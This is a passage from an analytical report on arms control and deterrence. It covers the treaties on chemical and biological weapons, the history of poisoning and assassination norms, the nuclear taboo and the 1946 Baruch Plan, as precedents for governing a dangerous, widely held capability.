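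At a lunchtime event in Geneva that December, American officials suggested that AI could help governments fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research, spot outbreaks early and investigate who had caused them. According to The Trench, the main speaker mentioned verification in his last paragraph, without connecting it to AI. Some of these uses sound worthwhile, and early warning of an unusual outbreak would have helped in Sverdlovsk. But software that analyses the yearly reports can't find what a government has left out unless it can compare them with other information.

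The formal negotiations have taken place since 2022 in a working group that decides by consensus. In February 2026 everyone accepted that the next review conference, due in 2027, should set up a further group on compliance and verification, but CBW Events reports that they disagreed about what it should discuss. The United States wanted verification to focus on the ban itself and the duty to destroy existing weapons. Many other countries wanted it to cover more, in some cases every part of the treaty, including the promise to share biology for peaceful purposes. They also disagreed about whether the text should mention "legally binding" measures.

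By the end of August delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the working group's report, including nearly everything on verification. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, though the United States still had questions about the term "legally binding". One of the hardest remaining issues was how far exporters may restrict sales of biological materials and equipment, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the process might collapse without an agreement.

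The last session will take place on 7–11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Even if it succeeds, the convention will have no inspectors. The 2027 conference would have to approve the new group, which would then have to agree on the measures that negotiators failed to agree on in 2001. Some delegates have privately wondered whether a different forum might work better. CBW Events calls the Geneva Protocol an obvious choice, since investigations of alleged attacks would fall within its scope.

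### The Geneva Protocol

The Geneva Protocol bans the use of poison gas and bacteria in war but lets states make and store them. Vaynman and Volpe point out that it restricts only the most observable thing states can do with these weapons. It therefore needs no inspectors. Many members reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so in practice they promised only not to use such weapons first.

Several states used chemical or biological weapons after the 1925 Geneva Protocol banned their use in war. Italy, which had ratified the protocol, dropped mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and civilians in 1935 and 1936. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas in China from 1937 and spread plague and other diseases there. Egypt used gas in Yemen in the 1960s, and Iraq used it against Iran and then against its own Kurdish citizens in the 1980s. In each case the victims had little or no gas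 to use in return, at least when the attacks began.

The attackers were usually fairly easy to identify. Red Cross doctors treated gas victims in Ethiopia, and UN specialists confirmed in 1984 that someone had used mustard gas on Iranian troops, who were fighting only Iraq. But the attackers suffered few consequences. The League of Nations had already imposed weak sanctions on Italy for invading Ethiopia, and it lifted them a few months after Italy won. The United States protected the leaders of Japan's biological programme from prosecution in exchange for their data. The Security Council criticised Iraq but did not impose sanctions on it for the gas attacks, while the American government gave Iraq intelligence. Iran then started its own chemical weapons programme.

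These cases support Iklé's warning that detection achieves little if nobody is willing to act on it. Iran knew which country had gassed its soldiers and could prepare to respond, but a country that couldn't identify its attacker would lack even that option.

### Why armies hardly used gas in the Second World War

The main powers entered the Second World War expecting gas attacks and built up huge stocks of gas, but they hardly used it against one another on the battlefield. Historians have offered several explanations.

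One reason was fear of retaliation. In May 1942 Churchill warned that if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, Britain would drop it on German cities, and Roosevelt made a similar threat on behalf of all the Allies a year later. Germany had secretly developed nerve agents, which were far deadlier than anything the Allies had. But when Hitler asked about them in 1943, a leading chemist told him that the Allies could probably make them too. The Allies hadn't actually discovered nerve agents, but Hitler could not tell what his enemies were hiding, and this seems to have made him more careful.

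Another explanation is that gas didn't suit the armies. It slows attackers as well as defenders, so it fitted badly with the fast advances German generals wanted. The German army also depended on hundreds of thousands of horses, which were hard to protect. Many officers on all sides disliked gas and had done little to prepare for using it. When Churchill asked his military chiefs in July 1944 to consider gas attacks on Germany, they advised against it because they doubted gas would be decisive and expected the Germans to retaliate.

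Moral revulsion may have helped too, but it can't explain Hitler's restraint, since his government was murdering millions of people with poison gas in its camps. (People sometimes credit his own experience of being gassed in 1918. The camps make that story hard to believe as well.)

Fear of retaliation best explains the overall pattern. Germany gassed defenceless prisoners, Italy gassed Ethiopians and Japan gassed Chinese troops, but all three largely avoided using gas on enemies who could respond with it. The military objections probably mattered most early in the war, when the threats were less explicit. Fear of retaliation explains less well why Hitler didn't order a gas attack in the spring of 1945, when he had very little left to lose.

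The Geneva Protocol itself seems to have helped mainly by setting a clear limit that both sides could recognize. The threat of retaliation kept them within that limit, but it required each side to know who had broken it. An enemy with the capability considered in this report could have struck London without giving Churchill any reason to bomb Berlin in particular.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

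The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and came into force in 1997, bans chemical weapons altogether. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has about 500 staff in The Hague, check that countries comply. The Biological Weapons Convention has a support office with a handful of staff.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare their stocks and factories. Inspectors then watch them destroy the weapons and regularly visit chemical plants that could make more. Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023. A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory at short notice, but no government has ever done so.

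The reason chemical weapons got inspectors and biological weapons did not is unclear. Vaynman and Volpe explain that chemical weapons had only a niche role in armed forces, so inspections threatened few military secrets. Chemical companies did worry about their trade secrets and pressed for limits on what inspectors could see. But Vaynman and Volpe rate modern biological technology the same as chemical technology: hard to distinguish from civilian work, little used by armed forces and widely used in industry. They still place biology, but not chemistry, in the "dead zone".

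Two other differences probably mattered. A chemical arsenal consists of many tonnes of material, which inspectors can weigh and watch burn, whereas a biological programme can destroy its stock and grow a new one from a small sample. Governments also finished negotiating the chemical treaty just after the Cold War, when Russia and the United States were unusually willing to accept each other's inspectors.

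### Syria

Syria did not belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention in August 2013, when a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people. The American government counted more than 1,400 dead. The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia brokered a deal under which President Bashar al-Assad would join the convention and give up his chemical weapons. He declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country by ship in June 2014.

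Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, had kept back some of his chemical weapons. Inspectors' samples contained traces of agents he had never declared. His forces also dropped chlorine on rebel areas from 2014. No treaty could stop them from having chlorine, since cities use it to clean their water. In April 2017 they killed more than 80 people with sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun.

Investigators could identify the attacker partly because only the government and its allies had aircraft in the area and partly because the sarin closely resembled the stock Syria had handed over. Assad and Russia blamed the rebels or said the attacks were staged. When a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW found the government responsible for Khan Shaykhun, Russia vetoed renewing the investigation's mandate. Members of the OPCW, where no country has a veto, then voted 82 to 24 to let it assign blame itself.

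The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base in 2017 after a chemical attack, and Britain and France joined it in further strikes after another chemical attack in 2018. The OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Assad stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024. A few months later, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have been connected to his chemical programme, several times as many as he had declared.

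Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, observe that Syria's violations didn't lead many other countries to use chemical weapons. They argue that a treaty can survive cheating if other members expose the violator and make a serious effort to enforce the rules. The record since then is a little worse, though chemical weapons use is still far from widespread. The OPCW has found riot-control gas, which the convention forbids as a weapon of war, in samples from Ukrainian trenches, and the United States has accused Russia and Sudan of using more dangerous chemicals.

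### The Novichok poisonings

Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons under inspection in September 2017. Less than six months later, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury, England, with a nerve agent from the Novichok group. Skripal, his daughter and a police officer survived. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman whose partner had found a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison, died in July 2018.

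The British government took eight days to accuse Russia in public. Its scientists had identified the poison as a type developed in the Soviet Union, and Skripal was an obvious target for Russian intelligence. Police later traced two suspects through camera footage and travel records, and journalists identified them as officers of Russian military intelligence. Russia denied responsibility. More than 20 countries together expelled over 150 Russian diplomats, and in 2019 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added Novichok agents to its list of controlled chemicals.

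The penalties don't seem to have deterred Moscow. In August 2020 someone poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in Siberia, and laboratories in several countries again found a Novichok agent. He recovered, but died in a Russian prison in 2024. Britain was still adding penalties in July 2026, when it sanctioned seven Russian scientists and two laboratories. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) reports that the British government links them to the Salisbury attack and to a chemical it believes killed Navalny.

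Novichok was a poor choice for an attacker who wanted to stay anonymous, because hardly anyone else could have made it. Some observers think Russia wanted people to guess that it was responsible. If the ingredients had been in every household, investigators could have learned almost nothing about the attacker from the poison.

### How many states cheat

Sceptics conclude from the Soviet case that a ban without inspections is worthless, because only honest states disarm. Defenders reply that most states have never wanted these weapons. CBW Events acknowledges that people often call the biological convention weak, but counts it as an underlying success that biological weapons never became as widespread as many commentators had feared.

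Three of the nearly 190 members of the Biological Weapons Convention, less than 2 per cent, have been proven to violate it, but one of them ran the largest biological weapons programme ever. In 1989 the director of the CIA said that at least ten countries were working on biological weapons. The American government now accuses only two of having offensive programmes. If those assessments are roughly right, interest in these weapons has declined, even though the convention still has no inspectors.

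Inspections have not prevented cheating either. Syria and Russia both violated the Chemical Weapons Convention, and after Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, Libya's new government revealed mustard gas shells he had hidden. Inspectors have mainly helped states that wanted to disarm prove that they were doing so. Such proof is valuable. In the 1970s, for example, Soviet officials might have been less suspicious if they could have watched the Americans disarm.

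One reason to be careful with these numbers is that successful cheating never enters the record. The world learned the full story of the Soviet, Iraqi and South African biological programmes only after those governments had lost a war or fallen from power. Governments that have avoided both may have kept their secrets. If half of all secret programmes eventually come to light, three exposures suggest about six programmes. If only one in ten does, they suggest about thirty. Thirty seems too many, since intelligence agencies have never publicly accused nearly that many governments, but there could have been several more than three.

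The other problem is that states tend to ban weapons they don't much want. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said privately that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons anyway. Lewis describes biological weapons as easy to make but unpredictable, hard to deploy and liable to infect the attacker, though he exaggerates how rarely they have been used, leaving out Japan's attacks in China. A state gives up little by renouncing an unreliable weapon when it has a better one. The capability is reliable by definition, so a ban on it is probably less promising than the wide acceptance of these bans suggests.

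The Soviet case is also somewhat reassuring. The Soviet Union broke the ban by secretly acquiring biological weapons on a vast scale, but nobody has shown that it ever used them against another country. Because an outbreak can look natural, these weapons offered a better chance of a deniable attack than any others in its arsenal. Soviet leaders may have doubted that they would escape blame, or they may have had nothing to gain from an epidemic in peacetime. Their example is less reassuring about a weapon that thousands of people could own.

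| | Geneva Protocol (1925) | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What does it forbid?** | Use in war | Developing, making and having the weapons | Developing, making, having and using them |
| **Could others detect preparation?** | Often not, but preparation was legal | Rarely | At declared sites; hidden stocks often escaped notice |
| **Could defenders block an attack?** | Partly, with masks | Partly, with vaccines and drugs | Partly, with masks and protective clothing |
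| **Could victims attribute an attack?** | Usually, in open war | Doubtful if the outbreak looked natural | Yes in Syria and Salisbury, despite denials |
| **Which members cheated?** | Italy, Egypt, Iraq | Soviet Union, South Africa, Iraq | Libya, Syria, Russia |
| **How did the world find out?** | Victims, doctors, UN specialists | An accident, defectors, inspections after a war, changes of government | The attacks themselves, inspectors' samples, changes of government |
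| **What happened to them?** | Very little | Private pressure on Moscow; sanctions on Iraq, mostly for other reasons | Air strikes on Syria, expulsions of Russian diplomats, sanctions |

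## Restraint without inspectors: poison, assassination and the nuclear taboo

People refrain from some ways of killing because they and those around them think them wrong, whether or not a treaty forbids them. Scholars of international relations call this kind of shared expectation a *norm*. A norm can restrain people through conscience or fear of disgrace. Fear of disgrace depends on attribution, because nobody can shame an attacker they can't identify. A norm against using the capability would therefore have to rely almost entirely on conscience.

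### Poison before forensic chemistry

Poison is the closest historical parallel to the capability, although it usually kills one person at a time. Until the nineteenth century it was cheap, its effects looked like illness, and no chemist could reliably detect it in a body.

Political poisoning seems to have been much rarer in the courts of late medieval Europe than legend suggests. The historian Franck Collard found 132 reports of it between 1250 and 1500, mostly in French sources. In *Gifteinsatz und politische Gewalt*, he classes 36 as plots discovered in time, 42 as resting only on rumour, and 54 as fairly well supported by chronicles, letters or court records. Even so, he thinks there were no more than about ten real cases. The few modern scientific studies have mostly failed to confirm the suspicions, and killers generally preferred daggers and swords.

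The norm may explain part of this. A Roman imperial ruling, which a medieval pope later quoted, held that killing by poison was worse than killing by the sword. But poison also had practical drawbacks. Honour required people to take revenge openly, and a secret murder did nothing to intimidate other enemies. Machiavelli thought poisoners were more likely to be discovered than other assassins, because they often needed many accomplices and long preparation.

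Conscience didn't restrain everyone. Around 1400 the Venetian government ordered the poisoning of enemies as part of its foreign policy. Collard also suggests that poison was more tempting in France, where a king's rivals had to appear loyal, than in England, where they fought him openly. If so, fear of disgrace led some people to kill secretly rather than not kill.

Courts had trouble proving poisoning. *Sauver l'empoisonné, confondre et châtier l'empoisonneur* (Collard, 2019) cites an English legal treatise of the late thirteenth century which held that combat should decide such cases, since a secret killing had no witnesses. In 1397 the elderly Otho of Grandson, accused of having the Count of Savoy poisoned, died in such a duel against a much younger man. Other courts tortured suspects. Punishments were savage (England introduced boiling alive in 1531), which may have partly made up for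 the small chance of conviction. Duels and torture are poor ways to find the guilty, so innocent people also had much to fear.

The norm also did little to reassure anyone. Princes employed tasters and commissioned books on poisons. A Burgundian chronicler wrote that when a powerful man died, people blamed human wickedness more often than nature. Doctors in German lands sometimes hung a supposedly poisoned prince by his feet to drain the poison. Albert of Austria survived this treatment in 1295 but lost an eye. Outsiders suffered far more from the fear of poison. French authorities burned lepers in 1321 for supposedly poisoning wells, and during the Black Death mobs killed thousands of Jews on the same charge, which the victims had no way to disprove.

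### What changed after the Marsh test

In 1836 the English chemist James Marsh published a sensitive test for arsenic, the most common poison in murder cases. Watson (2020), in *Poisoning Crimes and Forensic Toxicology since the Eighteenth Century*, reports 83 poisoning trials at London's main criminal court between 1739 and 1878. Twenty took place in the first hundred years and 63 in the last forty.

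Part of the rise in poisoning cases probably came from the test exposing murderers who would previously have escaped, but Watson finds that the rise started in the late 1820s, before Marsh published. She thinks that the crime itself became more common as shops sold cheap rat poison, and that doctors and the public also became more watchful. In *A Victorian Phenomenon*, Watson points to burial clubs, a form of funeral insurance that expanded quickly just before 1840 and gave some people a financial reason to kill.

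The test was also less reliable than its reputation suggested. *A "Pennurth of Arsenic for Rat Poison"* (Bartrip, 1992) notes that it gave contradictory results in the French trial of Marie Lafarge in 1840. In 1859 one of Britain's leading toxicologists bungled a newer arsenic test in another murder case.

Poisoning later declined. France recorded 294 cases in the early 1850s and 34 in the last five years of the century. Better chemistry probably deterred some poisoners, but arsenic also became harder to get. Until 1851 anyone in Britain could buy it, and a magazine described a little girl asking a grocer for two ounces of arsenic along with flour and red herrings. The Arsenic Act of that year made sellers record their customers' names and colour the powder. Watson credits the law with a significant fall in arsenic poisonings, though murder in general was becoming rarer too. People had condemned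 poisoning for centuries, so the norm against it can't explain why it rose and then fell.

Still, very few people used poison even when it was easiest to obtain. In the 1840s, about 17 people a year stood trial in England and Wales for murder or attempted murder by poison, roughly one per million in a population of about 16 million. These cases made up a fifth of all trials for murder or attempted murder.

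The true figures must have been higher, by an unknown amount. If investigators caught only one poisoner in five but everyone who used another method, poison was involved in more than half of all murders and attempts. But even at ten times the recorded rate, 99,999 of every 100,000 people poisoned nobody in a given year. The norm can't explain all of this, because many of them must have had no one they wanted dead. That is a low rate for an ordinary weapon, but for one that could destroy a city, even the recorded rate would mean 17 attacks a year in a country of that size.

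### Why rulers condemned poison and gas

*Poison Weapons Taboo* contrasts two of several theories about why people consider poison especially wicked. Michael Mandelbaum suggested that humans have an inborn aversion to toxic substances, because ancestors who avoided them were more likely to survive. The political scientist Richard Price thinks that the authorities wanted to keep "an indefensible weapon" out of struggles for power. Poison could allow a cook, for example, to kill a king whom an army couldn't reach.

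If the taboo comes from an inborn disgust, it would restrain even someone who was sure of remaining anonymous, but it would apply only to poisons, and hardly anyone feels disgust at glass and batteries. If Price is right, governments would have strong reason to stigmatise a weapon that made their armies useless. They might persuade most of their citizens, but people who wanted to overthrow those governments would have much less reason to agree.

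In *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, Price asks why chemical weapons carry a stigma that most other new weapons have escaped. The stigma is partly an accident of timing. According to an account republished by Bunk, nobody had developed gas shells when delegates at The Hague banned them in 1899, so states gave up very little. The ban didn't stop armies from using gas in the First World War, but it meant that people already regarded gas as illegitimate when it appeared.

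Price argued in *Taboo or Not Taboo* that the 2013 sarin attack on Ghouta in Syria had strengthened the norm against chemical weapons. Both sides denied using them, and governments and the public were outraged. Syria's later chemical attacks make this look too optimistic, though the government kept denying them. A government that has to deny using a weapon is at least worried about disgrace. Someone who attacked with the capability would not have to deny it, because nobody could credibly accuse them.

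### Killing foreign leaders

Ward Thomas makes a similar argument about power in *Norms and Security* (2000), which traces the norm against assassinating foreign leaders. He argues that great powers prohibited assassination because the ban strengthened their position against weaker states and groups. It also made war, at which the great powers excelled, seem the legitimate kind of violence. In *Another tool against terror* (2001), he calls assassination a "weapon of the weak" because it requires secrecy and determination instead of a large army.

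The norm against assassination sometimes affected what officials did. In 1806 a man approached the British foreign secretary, Charles James Fox, with a plan to murder Napoleon. Britain and France were at war, but Fox had the man arrested and warned the French.

Other explanations are harder to rule out. Time's *Assassination as Foreign Policy* attributes the restraint of European rulers partly to chivalry and partly to the fact that killing a rival monarch invited retaliation. A king who had another murdered also set a precedent that endangered himself. Killing a leader may also achieve little. In 1944 British agents planned to shoot Hitler, although Thomas wrote that the norm had shielded even him. They never tried, partly because some officers thought his blunders were helping the Allies.

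Foreign states killed only ten national leaders between 1875 and 2004, according to data cited in the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Assassinating Sovereigns and American Foreign Policy* (2020). This count overstates their restraint because it omits failed attempts. The United States, for instance, repeatedly and secretly tried to kill Fidel Castro. Governments that hide their plots seem to fear exposure more than they object to murder, and a weapon that no one could trace to them would remove that fear.

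### The assassination norm in 2026

President Gerald Ford banned American government employees from engaging in political assassination in 1976. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States began killing suspected terrorists openly, and in January 2020 it killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Duroy and Trenta (2026), in *Is the International Norm Against Assassination Dead?*, write that neither country had directly killed a sitting head of state before. They think the two governments' openness about the killing matters as much as the killing itself. American officials had described the possible deaths of Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi in air strikes as incidental, but this time both governments publicly embraced Khamenei's death.

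In a reply, *Does International Law Prohibit the Assassination of State Leaders?* (2026), Donzé doubts that a specific legal rule against such assassinations ever existed. Treaties and custom give leaders special protection mainly when they are abroad, and Khamenei was at home. Duroy and Trenta answer that they meant a social norm and that such a killing would usually break the general ban on using force anyway.

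Thomas warned in 2001 that if the United States abandoned the norm against assassination, it would be "reshuffling a deck that was stacked in its favor". The United States broke the norm anyway, and Cronin (2020), in *The Age of Open Assassination*, repeated the warning after Soleimani's death. One possible reason for the breach is that precise missiles and good surveillance have made assassination useful to strong states as well as weak ones. If great powers supported the norm because it served them, it isn't surprising that they abandoned it when they thought it no longer did.

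Fear of reprisal didn't prevent the killing either. Iranian officials had authorised attempts to kill President Trump and his advisers after Soleimani's death, according to the South China Morning Post's *Assassinations unleashed under Trump haunt Iran war endgame* (2026). In July 2026 Israel gave Washington intelligence about new plots. Trump said that month that he might kill more of Iran's leaders, while acknowledging the danger to himself (Nerozzi, *Trump contemplates assassinating more Iranian leaders, warns he 'may be gone too'*, 2026).

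Khamenei's death did not bring down Iran's political system, as Yeganeh points out in *Why Decapitation Doesn't Necessarily Defeat a Regime* (2026). This may make other governments less keen to copy the attack, but their restraint would come from calculation and could disappear if a later assassination did bring down a regime.

### The nuclear taboo

No government has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation can explain why the superpowers never attacked each other with them, but not as well why the United States accepted a stalemate in Korea and a defeat in Vietnam against enemies who had none. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that first use gradually became so shameful that leaders hardly considered it. Her evidence includes records of American officials who felt held back. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed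 that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo around atomic weapons. Other people's disapproval seems to have restrained them more than their own consciences did.

Restraint also had practical reasons. In 1967 scientists advising the Pentagon studied the use of small nuclear weapons in Vietnam. They found no decisive military advantage, partly because there were few suitable targets. They warned that the enemy's allies might supply similar weapons for use on crowded American bases, and that guerrillas elsewhere would learn from the example. Each of these was a reason against an attack, so the decision not to use the weapons is weak evidence of how strong the taboo was.

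Experiments can separate these motives better. A true taboo should hold even when breaking it becomes more useful, as the Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) explains. For *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in Syria. The United States could attack the site with conventional or nuclear missiles, and either attack would kill about 1,000 civilians. When both had a 90 per cent chance of success, 19 per cent of respondents preferred the nuclear attack. When the conventional attack's chance fell to 45 per cent, 51 per cent did. Most opponents of nuclear use seemed worried about setting a precedent that other countries might follow against America or its allies.

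Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tried a harsher scenario in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). The United States is at war with Iran and expects to lose 20,000 more soldiers if it marches on Tehran. It could try to force a surrender by bombing the city of Mashhad instead. Respondents saw different versions of the bombing:

| Bombing of Mashhad | Civilians killed | Share who preferred it to the march on Tehran |
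|---|---|---|
| **Conventional** | 100,000 | 67% |
| **Nuclear** | 100,000 | 56% |
| **Nuclear** | 2 million | 48% |

When the number of deaths was the same, using a nuclear bomb reduced support by 11 percentage points, which suggests a real but fairly weak aversion to nuclear weapons. Killing 20 times as many people reduced support by only another 8 points.

Foreign opinion may not restrain governments much either. An American policy paper of 1950 predicted that people abroad would object to American nuclear use more than Americans would. Schwartz (2024) tested this idea with surveys in the United States and India that varied which country carried out a nuclear attack. Respondents supported attacks by allies and partners as much as attacks by their own government. Between 37 and 54 per cent approved even when a foreign country carried out the attack, according to a summary in Lawfare.

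These surveys measure the opinions of ordinary people given a few minutes to consider an imaginary war, and a president with real responsibility might be far more cautious. The targets in Schwartz's scenarios also had no nuclear weapons, so respondents didn't have to fear nuclear retaliation from them. The results are therefore less informative about a war between nuclear powers but more relevant to the capability, whose user also expects to escape retaliation.

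Averages can hide large differences between people. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which reports experiments using variations of the Iran scenario, finds that attitudes to nuclear use depend heavily on context and individual psychology. Nine governments might all be cautious enough, but if thousands of people had the capability, the risk of an attack would depend mostly on the least reluctant among them.

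### What a norm could do about the capability

The clearest benefit of a norm is that fewer people would be willing to attack. If each of a million people had a one-in-a-million chance of attacking in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year would be 63 per cent. If moral education or public revulsion dissuaded nine in ten of those who would otherwise attack, it would fall to about 10 per cent. With a billion people, the same reduction would still leave an expected 100 attacks a year, down from 1,000. The remaining attackers would be people who reject the norm, and more disapproval would probably not change their minds.

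A norm can also lead accomplices to report a plot, as Fox did when the would-be assassin approached him. If a plot needs ten helpers and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 40 per cent. If a stronger norm raises each helper's chance to 20 per cent, the chance that at least one reports it rises to about 89 per cent. Such reporting can't stop an attacker who needs no help and tells nobody.

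Fear of setting a precedent would remain even if attackers were anonymous, because everyone would learn that somebody had used the capability and got away with it. That fear might restrain a government that was one of five owners, but it would give one person among a million owners much less reason to hold back, since someone else would probably set the precedent anyway.

Reassuring others would be the hardest part, because an actor who would never strike looks exactly like one who is waiting for a good opportunity. Medieval princes had this problem with dinner guests who might poison them. In the earlier example, an actor who could remove 100 others with one strike did better by striking if each was more than 0.69 per cent likely to attack. Suppose a strong norm has reduced the true likelihood to 0.1 per cent. The chance that all 100 hold back is then 90 per cent, and the actor should leave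 them alone. But if he believes the likelihood is 1 per cent, he puts that chance at only 37 per cent and will strike first unless his conscience stops him.

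## Placing the capability under a single authority

The simplest argument for central control is that if many independent holders can't make each other feel safe, one authority should either hold the capability alone or prevent anyone from having it. A hundred holders form 4,950 pairs, and in every pair either one may strike first because it fears the other. Ten holders form only 45 pairs, and a single holder has no other holder to fear.

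Domestic surveillance can't prevent an attack here, since the danger comes from the governments themselves. In the imaginary Cold War that Bostrom describes, where the first to fire survives, both superpowers would be better off if neither fired. But he thinks they could easily fail to arrange this, since states have often failed at easier problems. If an effective world authority existed, he writes, the solution would be trivial. The authority would order both sides to dismantle their weapons, and it would send inspectors wherever necessary to make sure that nobody rebuilt them. It might also keep some weapons of its own in case somebody did.

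The solution is trivial only once the authority exists. The hard part is creating a body that nuclear powers have to obey.

By 1958 Boulding thought that, because of technology, perhaps only a world state was still viable. He compared states to firms, which grow until they become too hard to manage. Large organisations suffer mainly from poor communication, so better communication allows larger states. Existing states also find it harder to survive as it becomes easier to send destruction over long distances.

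So far the opposite has happened. The United Nations had 82 members at the end of that year and has 193 now. Boulding's argument also fits hydrogen bombs better than it fits the capability. A large country may be safer from a distant enemy than a small one. But if individuals can destroy cities, large states are as unsafe as small ones, because even a world state would have all its possible attackers living inside it.

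Central control does not require a world state. Two of Kaplan's six international systems have a central authority. In one, a body such as the United Nations is strong enough to prevent war, but nations survive and keep competing. In the other, the central authority absorbs all the nations. The most serious attempt at central control so far, the 1946 American plan for atomic energy, was closer to the first system.

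### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946, advisers including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer completed the Acheson-Lilienthal Report for the US State Department. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain that the advisers didn't think inspections would be enough. They wanted a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. Countries could still have their own power stations, under licence.

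Ownership by a single authority makes inspection much easier when a technology's civilian and military uses look alike. If governments may enrich uranium for power stations, an inspector who finds an enrichment plant has to work out what it is for. That is unnecessary if only the authority may enrich uranium, because any other enrichment plant is illegal. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946, called such a plant an "unambiguous danger signal" in his speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946).

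Baruch kept the report's main idea but put much more weight on punishment. Penalties would apply to anyone who illegally held a bomb or material for one, seized the authority's property or obstructed its work, and no great power could use its veto to protect a violator. He argued that there would be no time for long debates, because a government that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within a year, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

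The United States would give up its own bombs last. The steps were roughly these:

1. Governments would agree on a charter that set out the authority's powers and the stages to follow.
2. The authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its control.
3. It would take over the dangerous plants, while the United States gradually shared more of what it knew.
4. Once the controls and punishments were working, countries would stop making bombs and dispose of those they had.

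Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all of them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

Either order of steps would have exposed one side. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits while the United States was still making bombs. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, secrecy about its uranium and about its scientific progress, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

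Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Soviet Union loses 6 units by opening up and gains 10 if the United States disarms. Opening up first is then worthwhile only if it thinks the United States is more than 60 per cent likely to keep its promise to disarm. If the two sides could divide the exchange into ten equal steps, the Soviet Union would never risk more than 0.6 units at a time, and it would need much less trust. But secrets are hard to divide. A map of the uranium mines and atomic plants is also a list of targets, and nobody can take it back if the other side stops cooperating.

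### Why the plan failed

At the end of December 1946, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The abstentions were enough to stop it because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. According to *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy's OSTI, the plan had no real chance of adoption by early 1947.

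Baruch made abolishing the veto a central issue, but critics such as the columnist Walter Lippmann thought it hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it regardless of the Security Council's rules, and if they were not willing to fight, abolishing the veto would not help.

The Soviet government had more basic objections. It expected the Americans and their allies to dominate the authority, and it feared that inspectors would find its atomic plants and make them easier to attack. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses his papers to show that he followed the negotiations closely. In November 1946 he approved adding international inspections to the Soviet proposal, after a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose all verification. He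 may have done this only to strengthen the Soviet position in the debate. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

The Americans were also reluctant to give up their atomic bombs. President Truman refused to do so without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build one, according to the Los Alamos National Laboratory. The United States was rapidly sending its soldiers home, and many officials thought it needed the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe. They also expected to stay ahead for many years, so an arms race didn't worry them much.

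Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. That seems right to me, since neither leader wanted what the other was offering.

Even if every country had signed, the plan would have depended on the fact that bombs need uranium or plutonium. Baruch called tight control of these raw materials "a keystone of the plan". The same approach would fail for a weapon made from glass, metal and batteries, because no authority could own the world's supply of them. The advisers also believed that the authority could safely give countries "denatured" nuclear fuel that was useless for bombs, which turned out to be technically impossible.

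### War to keep a monopoly

If other countries won't accept central control, the first country to get a weapon can try to use force to stop them from building their own. In the late 1940s several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot wanted the United States to demand that Moscow accept Baruch's plan, and to bomb its atomic plants if it refused. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, better known as a pacifist, wanted America to threaten war as part of a scheme for world peace. A man who heard him speak recalled that he went further and argued for a nuclear attack, on the grounds that a later war between two nuclear powers would be infinitely worse.

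Zaidi and Dafoe list many reasons why the United States didn't attack. It had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 a year later. The Soviet army could have occupied much of Europe in response, and American voters were tired of war. Planners also didn't know where to aim. If a country has ten secret plants and an attacker has an independent 80 per cent chance of finding each one, the chance of finding them all is only 11 per cent.

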